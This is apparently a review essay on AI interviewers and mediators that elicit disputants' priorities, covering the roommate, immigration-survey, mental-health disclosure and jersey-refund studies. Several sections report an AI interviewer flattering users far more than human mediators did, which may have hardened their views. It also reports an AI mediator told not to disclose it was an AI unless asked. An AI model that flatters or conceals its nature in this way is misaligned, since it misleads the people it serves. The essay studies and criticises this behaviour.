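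The paper doesn't state what the errors were measured against. Most of the 11 items resemble questions in the survey, so the benchmark was probably the participants' own answers. It matters whether they gave those answers before or after the conversation, because an interviewer that encourages people in whatever they have just said may push their later ratings towards its own predictions, and so seem to understand them better than it does.

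The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. A system that predicted the average rating for everyone would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the ratings, which is often close to 1 on a five-point scale. The mediators may therefore have done little better than this baseline, and the AI's lead over it is unknown. Su and colleagues' interviews looked informative until they were compared with always guessing the most common answer. But the AI's error fell as the conversation went on, which suggests it was learning something from what people told it.

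The mediators also had a harder job, because they had to hold a conversation and estimate the ratings at the same time, while the AI had a separate part only for prediction. Bergen and Kraus recommend this division of labour, which seems sensible. A human mediator could also let software estimate the ratings while she talks.

### Ratings are not hidden interests

Even a perfect score on this task would not show that the AI can find hidden preferences, because a rating of how much quiet hours matter is a stated preference. Participants gave their ratings before any interview, by answering three survey questions in less than a minute. If the AI predicts those ratings after a ten-minute interview, it has only recovered what the survey had already recorded.

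The rating also leaves out the interest behind it. One student may want quiet because she sleeps badly, and another because her roommate's boyfriend has practically moved in and she doesn't want to say so. Both might give quiet hours a 5, but earplugs or a thicker door would help only the first. The study didn't measure whether the interviewer learned a student's reason. The reports for mediators might contain such reasons, but nobody has assessed the reports yet. Bergen and Kraus plan to ask trained mediators to do so.

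The role-play weakens the test further. Bergen and Kraus describe fixed preferences for the two fictional roommates but none for the participant, who presumably drew on her own tastes or made some up. She had no lease and no history with the roommates, so she had little reason to conceal anything. She also never went on to negotiate with them, so no later choice could show whether her ratings were accurate. If she invented her views on guest policy during the conversation, the interviewer was helping to create them.

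### An interviewer that agrees too much

Participants often described the AI as too positive. Bergen and Kraus had GPT-4o mark the messages that affirmed the user, and a person then removed any it had marked wrongly. The AI affirmed users in 36.6% of its messages, while the human mediators did so in 18.9% of theirs.

Participants who talked with the AI also rated the three issues as more important afterward than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked with a human mediator rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment and the fall as flexibility, and they suspect that the flattery was responsible.

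This is plausible, because someone whose mediator keeps telling her that her wishes are reasonable may start to treat them as rights. The AI's users also became significantly more willing to stay true to their principles, which could mean that they too were treating their wishes as rights. Kirk and colleagues found that training models on users' ratings made them more flattering, so an interviewer tuned to please people might encourage this more often.

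The evidence is thin, though. Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the change in importance, and they had no group that rated the issues twice without an interview. They did not vary the amount of affirmation while holding the rest of the conversation constant, and the human mediators must have differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. For example, the mediators may have spent more time on trade-offs or described the roommates more sympathetically.

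A rise in importance isn't necessarily bad, either. A student who rates quiet hours at 3 might be asked about exams, remember last spring, and raise her rating to 5. A good interviewer would want to surface that kind of hidden preference. But another student might reach the same rating because the AI had agreed with her six times. A fall is just as ambiguous, since a mediator may have helped someone see what she could give up or talked her out of something she needed.

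To tell these cases apart, the interviewer could ask what changed her mind, but a fluent reason is weak evidence. A better test would be to ask for the ratings again a week later, and once more after she has heard her roommates' side. A preference she had overlooked should be more likely to remain both times than one that came from flattery.

The effect on a deal depends on which ratings rise. If a user comes to care twice as much about every issue, the trades she would make between them stay the same, though she may be quicker to walk out. If the AI inflates only the issue she happened to discuss most, a mediator will give her more on that issue and less on another she needed more.

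### The second version

Bergen and Kraus revised the instructions and tested the new version on 22 students. They told the AI to affirm users less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They added a stage in which users considered how likely their plan was to succeed and what they would do if it failed. They also let the critic issue warnings as well as rejections, and gave it new grounds for rejecting a message, including empty praise.

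Affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' rate. The critic intervened on 22.2% of messages, compared with 2.6% in Study 1. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, by 0.73 points. Trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome each rose by 0.41 points, but neither change was significant. Bergen and Kraus say the revision did not spoil the experience for users, but they concede that people may trust a less flattering interviewer less, and their samples are too small to settle the question.

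The results for Study 2 do not show whether the hardening of views went away. They include no ratings of importance, although the hardening was the reason for the revision and participants followed the same procedure as before. The study shows that developers can reduce flattery with a few lines of instruction, but not whether doing so makes anyone more flexible.

Bergen and Kraus also argue that a critic that checks one message at a time cannot catch flattery, because each kind remark is harmless and only the total does damage. They recommend monitoring whole conversations. That is good advice, but Study 1 was not a fair test of the critic, because the critic's instructions at that stage did not list empty praise as a reason to reject a message. The first AI was also told to be empathetic, and to affirm the user's progress and offer reassurance at the end, so some of the flattery was what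 the designers had asked for.

### Interviews that change opinions without flattery

A much larger experiment suggests that an interview can change what people say even when the interviewer tries to stay neutral. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) used seven-point scales to ask 2,243 Americans about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they met certain requirements, and about raising tariffs.

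The researchers, most of them at Ohio State University, randomly assigned people to five groups. The first group only answered the two policy questions. The second also explained each answer in response to a fixed prompt, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third explained each answer to an AI instructed to ask up to three follow-up questions without leading the respondent. The fourth talked to the AI before answering, and the fifth only talked to the AI. After some questions about personality and politics, everyone answered the two policy questions. Four of the groups had already answered them once, so the researchers could see who in those groups had changed their answers.

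Some people always change their answers, which is why the group with no follow-up is so useful. The other groups' results are differences from that group:

| After answering, the respondent explained the answer to | Extra people who changed their answer (immigration / tariffs) | Average move away from the middle of the scale (immigration / tariffs) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed "why?" question | 6 / 3 in 100 | 0.057 / 0.024 points |
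| An AI interviewer | 13 / 8 in 100 | 0.064 / 0.045 points |

The AI interview produced roughly twice as many extra changes as a fixed "why?" question. The moves towards the extremes were tiny, equivalent on immigration to about six people in a hundred moving one step further out. The move on immigration was nearly as large with the fixed question, though the evidence for the fixed question's effect was not conclusive on either issue. Austin and colleagues stress that AI interviews may polarise people. Their figures also fit the less dramatic explanation that having to justify an opinion makes people hold it slightly more firmly, whoever asks.

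Austin and colleagues compared each person's two answers, so they could detect opposite changes that would have cancelled out in Li and colleagues' study of stealing bread.

The order of the questions also affected some ratings and the reasons people gave. People who talked to the AI before giving their first rating were 0.35 points more supportive of letting immigrants stay, but no different on tariffs. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they gave a rating first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. The AI drew out more reasons per person than the fixed question did, 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But if people's reasons depend on when they are asked, an interviewer can't assume they held all of those reasons beforehand.

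Flattery can't easily explain these results. Austin and colleagues did not count affirming messages, but they found that the AI corrected respondents in about 6% of interviews and pushed back in about 5%. Those figures seem too high, because many of the flagged messages were ordinary requests for examples. The AI's most common fault was asking two questions at once.

The roommate study found a larger shift, 0.20 points on a shorter scale, though it measured importance rather than extremity. Perhaps flattery adds to the effect of explaining oneself. Views about an imaginary flat may also change more easily than views about immigration, which most Americans had heard debated for years. Many real disputes fall between the two. A tenant may have strong feelings about her deposit but none about who should repaint the hall until someone asks her.

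Austin and colleagues say that researchers have no clear way to decide whether the answer before or after an interview is the true one. In a negotiation, the later answer may be better if the user spent the interview thinking, and worse if she only rehearsed. A system should at least record both answers, because a mediator who sees only the final priorities can't know that quiet hours were a minor matter to her ten minutes earlier.

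### Whether people are franker with a machine

A user can also withhold information from an interviewer, even their own AI. One motive, which came up in the discussion of Mediator.ai, is to get a better deal. Another is embarrassment, which a machine interviewer might reduce.

The best-known evidence comes from *It's Only a Computer*, a University of Southern California study by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues. They recruited 239 adults to talk about their mental health with an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that software controlled the character, and others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its words. Regardless of what participants were told, software actually controlled the character for some of them and a person controlled it for the rest.

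People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6) and made less effort to look good, according to a questionnaire designed to detect this. Whether software was actually in control made no difference to either result. One participant who knew about the listeners said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Gratch and colleagues relied only on questionnaires, and analysed just 154 people after excluding, among others, those who had not believed what they were told. A companion paper from 2014, led by Gale Lucas, examined the interviews themselves. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that paper's finding that people disclosed more when they thought only a computer was listening.

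The US military uses an official form to ask returning service members about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and the answers go on their health records, where they may affect a career. In a later study, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) compared this form with an anonymous version and with the animated interviewer. The first sample, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, reported the most symptoms to the interviewer. In a second, larger sample, serving and former soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on the anonymous form, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

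Much of the difference from the official form probably came from who would see the answers. In an earlier study that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on an anonymous form as on the official one, with no interviewer involved. Lucas and colleagues attribute the interviewer's further advantage over the anonymous form to its nods, sympathy and follow-up questions. But the guardsmen always spoke to it after filling in the anonymous form, and it worded the questions slightly differently, which may also have affected their answers. The study also had no human interviewer, so it can't show that soldiers prefer machines to sympathetic people.

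#### Recent evidence for and against

Users of AI interviewers often say they feel freer to share. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged, though some of the 15 gave shallower answers without a human to keep them talking. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health app, participants told the app's diary about anxiety and the death of a relative, and said they would not normally share as much with other people. Neither finding is based on comparing these answers with what the same people would have told a human interviewer.

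Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a person. Most of them seem to have been equally comfortable with both, since nobody in the first of two surveys preferred the AI and only six people in the second did.

Other studies suggest instead that people disclose less to a chatbot than to a person. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor over chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust outweighed any relief at not being judged.

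The chatbot and the doctor over chat did not differ significantly, however, and many participants seem to have taken that doctor for a machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement that they had chatted with a machine 5.12 on average. The clearer result is that people preferred the imagined in-person conversation. They were also predicting what they would disclose, and in this kind of research there is reason to doubt people's predictions of their own behaviour.

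Two experiments varied what people believed about their conversation partner. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants revealed more to a chatbot when they thought it was a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that the AI had the advantage only when it was labeled as human. People may have wanted company in these conversations, whereas the patients in California were answering questions about symptoms. People might prefer a machine when they want to confess something and a person when they want to be understood, and a party to a dispute may want both.

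Bergen and Kraus's AI had instructions to introduce itself as the participant's mediator without mentioning that it was an AI, and to admit this if asked. This could have made some people warmer and others more guarded, depending on what they guessed. A product should tell people whether they are talking to an AI or a person, and a study of how frankly people speak must do so.

#### What people leave out

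An interviewer can sometimes notice that something is missing. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI with trained but non-expert people in short text interviews. Participants' answers to the AI were as relevant as those given to human interviewers and not detectably less specific, but participants skipped more of the AI's questions. The paper suggests that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that the AI's repeated probing may have become tiresome. An open refusal is more useful to a mediator than a polite evasion because it shows which subject to come back to.

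In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people who disliked talking about sensitive subjects such as discrimination often didn't tell the AI, but complained in the survey afterwards. Simulated participants were more likely to object during the interview. A developer who tested only with simulated participants could therefore wrongly expect users to speak up when a question goes too far.

### No evidence from real disputes

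None of these studies measured frankness among people in a real dispute. The closest ones concern mediation but measured other outcomes. A conference abstract from ALSA (2025) describes an online experiment with 1,000 people on mediation attached to a court. Participants were sceptical of AI at first and less so after trying it, and they often judged its settlement plans fairer than those drafted by humans. The abstract reports nothing about what they disclosed. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI and human mediators in experimental disputes and measured emotions and joint gains.

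Researchers could study real cases, because people already use such tools. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* lists AI coaches that prepare parties for mediation, and the American Arbitration Association offers an experimental chatbot with information on how to prepare. A court could randomly assign willing parties to pre-mediation with an AI or a human, tell them exactly who would read what they said, and count the facts and wishes they raised that were not in their written claims.

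Until someone does this, the medical results are a doubtful guide. Patients who describe their symptoms honestly can expect better treatment, but a tenant who admits that she would settle for half her deposit may get only that much. Telling a machine that doesn't judge her removes the embarrassment, but she still risks losing money. So an AI interviewer seems most likely to help people reveal wishes they hide out of pride or shame, such as the wish for an apology, and least likely to help them reveal the lowest offer they would take.

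Even then, privacy may matter more than whether the interviewer is a machine. Gratch and colleagues' participants relaxed because they believed nobody was listening, and the soldiers knew that their interviews would not reach the army. Bergen and Kraus's system writes a report for a human mediator. If it tells users this at the start, it loses some of the privacy that made people frank in those experiments.

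People may also tell a machine things they want to keep from everyone else. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* makes this point about mental health, where patients may confide in an AI but still hide their distress from other people. The customer who quarrelled over landscaping might have told a chatbot about the break-up but refused to let it tell the mediator, who would then have kept discussing the garden. Before writing its report, the AI could show the customer each sensitive item and ask whether to pass it on, leave it out or put it in vaguer terms, such as "an explanation matters more than the money".

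## A refund dispute: how priorities shift while people argue

The students in the roommate study never had to argue for their priorities with their roommates. Hale and Gratch asked people for their priorities before and after a heated dispute. They mainly wanted to know whether an AI mediator could calm the parties and help them find a deal, but they also mention in a single sentence that the priorities people gave afterwards matched the earlier ones only moderately.

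### The jersey

The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes with 4,061 participants. A customer bought a $75 replica basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew. The customer says the website promised a Kobe Bryant jersey but the seller sent one for a player nobody has heard of. The seller says the site never named a player and that all sales are final. Each has posted an insulting review of the other. The two sides read different versions of the facts, so both can believe they are right.

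Hale and Gratch recruited 164 Americans to play the seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers and another recruit with no special training for 50, and the remaining 59 had no mediator. Before the argument, each seller divided 100 points among four goals. The AI buyer's points were fixed at the average for buyers in *KODIS*. A party's score is

U = Σ w × ℓ

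Here w is the number of points the party gave an issue, and ℓ is how well the issue turned out for that party, from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. Suppose a seller with average priorities agrees to a partial refund, both sides take down their reviews, and nobody apologises:

| Issue | Seller's points | Buyer's points | Seller scores | Buyer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 38.9 | 57 | 19.45 | 28.5 |
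| Buyer's review of the seller | 30.3 | 14 | 30.3 | 0 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 15.7 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Receiving an apology | 15.1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 49.75 | 44.5 |

If they also exchanged apologies, the seller would score about 65 and the buyer 57.5. The formula adds points for receiving an apology but subtracts none for making one, unlike the earlier example, in which apologising was as bad for B as losing $100. Real people do mind apologising, as in one *KODIS* dialogue where the seller angrily refuses to offer either a refund or an apology. The form has no place to record how much someone minds apologising, so this preference is hidden before the argument starts.

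Everyone received $3.50 for taking part. Sellers could earn up to $3 more, depending on how far they achieved the goals they had rated highly, but they got no bonus if either side walked away. The bonus gave sellers a reason to pursue their stated priorities, but not to state them honestly. A shrewd seller would have put all 100 points on whatever the buyer seemed most likely to concede, such as taking down a review.

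### Walking away from the bonus

More than half of the disputes (87 of 164) ended with one side walking away. In *KODIS*, only about 18% did, even though participants there still received $0.70 if they failed to agree. The AI buyer may have been unusually stubborn, and it walked away from some of the disputes itself.

In one published exchange, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey. The seller agreed at once, provided the AI buyer removed its review and apologised. The buyer accepted the return but wanted the seller's review removed too, and would not apologise unless the seller admitted the mistake. The seller replied, "I don't negotiate with customers like this," and the buyer ended the talks without a deal.

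With average priorities, a full refund and the removal of both reviews would have given this seller 30 points instead of none. If the seller's words were sincere, refusing to give in to a rude customer mattered more to them than the bonus, and no division of the 100 points could have expressed that. The form also scored every full refund as equally bad for the seller. This seller's position was that all sales were final, but the underlying interest seems to have been to avoid losing both the jersey and the money.

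### The second ranking

After the dispute, participants restated their priorities, and the average Spearman correlation with their original priorities was 0.58. This measure compares two rankings and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If a seller ranks four issues without ties and later swaps her top two, the correlation is 0.8. If she also swaps the bottom two, it falls to 0.6.

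An average of 0.58 could therefore mean that a typical seller made two small swaps, or that more than half kept the same order while the others' rankings were scrambled. Hale and Gratch don't say which is closer to the truth, or whether sellers with a mediator changed their rankings more than those without one.

Swapping just two priorities can change which deal is best. On the original points, the average seller scores 50 for the deal in the table and 55 for giving no refund and leaving both reviews up. If she swaps the priorities of the refund and the buyer's review, the first deal scores 54 and the second 46. A mediator using her old points would recommend the deal she now likes less.

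### Noise and forgetting

Some of the mismatch would probably have appeared without any argument, because dividing 100 points is an unreliable way to measure priorities. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) collected people's priorities twice and used each set to choose among simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 88% of the time when people rated each item separately, but only 74% of the time when they divided points.

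Sellers may also have forgotten their first answers. The corresponding question in *KODIS* was an attention check to test whether participants remembered theirs, and the original form warned them that they would be asked again. If Hale and Gratch's sellers understood the question the same way, a low correlation might reflect poor memory rather than a change of mind. The two are hard to separate because people whose opinions have shifted often believe they always held the new one, as in the essay experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described.

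The experiment may contain the data for a partial check, because sellers entered their priorities a second time as they moved from the survey to the chat, before the argument began. If those two entries already differed, the dispute did not cause that part of the mismatch. A better check would be to have a group do something unrelated for the same length of time and then restate its priorities.

### Learning, anger and justification

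A seller might also have changed her priorities for good reasons. Her instructions did not mention the nephew. Learning about him, or finding out that the buyer was willing to send the jersey back, could make $75 seem less important.

Anger could have a similar effect on the seller's ranking, even if she learned nothing new. In the *KODIS* disputes that ended in a walkout, sellers tended to respond to the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer then became angrier. An angry seller may care more about an apology, or about keeping up a review that warns other shops, than she did when she filled in the form. Hale and Gratch scored the emotion in each message, so they could test whether the angriest sellers changed their rankings most.

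People may also adjust their priorities to fit what they have done. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), participants played students and financial aid officers negotiating a loan face to face. Participants came to like proposals more once they had made or accepted them. This fits dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to match their behaviour. Officers, but not students, also came to like proposals less when the other side made them. Rating the proposals in advance or talking briefly before the first offers changed these effects and how often the two sides agreed.

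A seller who gave a refund might therefore decide that the money had never mattered much, while one who walked out might decide that the dispute was a matter of principle. Comparing each seller's second ranking with what she won and lost would show whether this happened, but Hale and Gratch don't report one.

### What an offer does to the person who receives it

The 0.58 isn't proof that the argument changed anyone's priorities, because noise and forgetting could produce much the same result. An older experiment gives better evidence that bargaining can change priorities. Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* describes how 42 German students negotiated the rent, a lift and a balcony in a lease with a software landlord in 2005. The landlord's offers always included a lift for one group of students, never included a lift for a second, always included a balcony for a third,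 and never included a balcony for a fourth.

Afterwards, a second landlord offered everyone the same contract, and the students said how much lower the rent would have to be for them to give up the lift or the balcony. Those who had always been offered a lift wanted 2.6 times as much compensation for losing it as those who had never been offered one. For the balcony, they wanted eight times as much. Gimpel's explanation is that people start to feel they own what the other side has offered, even before they agree to anything, and then experience its removal as a loss.

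The offers each student saw were assigned at random, so neither noise nor forgetting should have produced a consistent difference between the groups. But each group had just 7 to 14 students, and the only reward was a €50 prize draw that did not depend on their answers. The ratios are therefore very uncertain, though both differences were statistically significant.

This finding is compatible with what Curhan and colleagues found. A tenant may dislike an offer because it comes from the landlord and still feel entitled to the lift it included.

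Gimpel also describes earlier results from Inspire, an online negotiation system in which users enter their preferences at the start. When a deal was inefficient according to those preferences, the system proposed alternatives that should have been better for both sides, but only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept them. The preferences of those who refused may have changed during the talks, or the system may have measured them badly at the start. They may also have been unwilling to resume negotiating or to admit that they could have done better.

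### A mediator that already knew the priorities

Hale and Gratch's AI mediator used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to rate the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides.

After the AI intervened, the average score for anger, fear and sadness combined in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether tempers would have cooled anyway, Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, or after messages from the human mediators. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

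The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. For example, it proposed either a full refund for the returned jersey, with the buyer paying for shipping, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical suggestion from a human mediator was that both sides would have to compromise.

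This may have helped the parties when their priorities differed enough to allow trades. Hale and Gratch measured the scope for trades as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of points, which is zero when both sides weigh the issues in the same proportions. It is only about 0.08 for the average seller and the AI buyer, because both care most about the refund, but about 0.77 for a seller who cares only about the buyer's review. As the scope for trades increased, the two sides' combined points improved in disputes with the AI mediator relative to those with a human one. This result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056), and the analysis left out disputes without a mediator. The AI mediator did not significantly reduce walkouts, which ended 47% of its disputes, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with none.

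Both the AI and the novice mediators could see how each side had divided its 100 points, so the AI did not have to discover that a seller cared more about her reputation than about $75. It did better than the novices because it made better use of that information. It also asked more questions about the parties' positions and the evidence for their claims, but Hale and Gratch don't report whether the answers revealed anything new.

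The points it had were also the original ones, and Hale and Gratch used them to calculate the joint gains. If a seller's priorities had really changed, a mediator who noticed and found a deal that suited her new priorities could have scored lower for it.

### How professional mediators find out

Professional mediators rarely start with a list of each party's priorities. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 mediators with an average of 13.6 years' experience and found that many begin a case with very little information.

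Mediators have to earn the parties' trust before they can learn much. They explain the mediation process and their own role, and they settle the agenda with the parties. Some also think about the room and the snacks. Thirteen of the 21 mediators also talk to each side separately. One, whom the paper calls Mae, said this lets people speak without having to save face in front of someone they don't trust. Another, Caleb, described a person who asks for the heating to be turned down but may be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia.

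Mediators can't impose a settlement, so they use questions to guide the parties. Seventeen of them use open questions to find the interests behind a demand, and some repeat back what a party has said so the party can correct it. They also test whether a plan is realistic, for example by privately asking a party whether they could afford a proposed payment.

The mediators are wary of proposing solutions too early. In one case, an AI suggested a settlement figure, and the parties became so attached to it that the talks stalled. Hale and Gratch's AI made frequent proposals, a more directive style than many of these mediators would choose.

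A mediator called Leo said that parties start with fixed positions but begin to shift if the mediation is going well. Garcia Ayala and colleagues therefore warn against AI agents that treat early preferences as stable goals, because they might defend positions that mediation is supposed to loosen. But a mediator could also be wrong to assume that every change is progress, especially if one party is intimidating the other. One mediator thought a session had gone well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not continue together.

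### When to ask again

An interviewer should ask again when a change in priorities would alter what it recommends. For the average seller, one deal scores 55 points and the other 50, but if her top two issues have swapped places, the first scores 46 and the second 54. If the chance of a swap is one in four, asking again before proposing a deal gains her about two points on average. Baarslag and Gerding's agent never needs to repeat a question because its user's preferences stay fixed, but in a dispute, an old answer becomes less reliable as the argument goes on.

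Instead of repeating the whole questionnaire, the interviewer can ask about the trade it is considering, such as "Would you now give a refund if the review came down?" Good times to ask are after a party learns an important fact and before the mediator proposes a deal. The question should be private, because a seller who tells the buyer that the refund matters less to her has made a concession.

A seller who has just been called a crook may want an apology more than anything, and the mediator needs to know that to calm things down. But her anger may pass, so the mediator should ask again after a break before building a deal around her answer. Gimpel similarly recommends that negotiation software ask for preferences again at the end of the talks before suggesting improvements, but that it wait a good while if the change is likely to be temporary.

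The interviewer should also ask the user what matters to her now before showing her earlier answer, since she might otherwise repeat it just to be consistent. If the two answers differ, it can show her both and ask what happened in between. Her explanation may be wrong, but a mediator can check a claim like "he offered to send it back" against the conversation.
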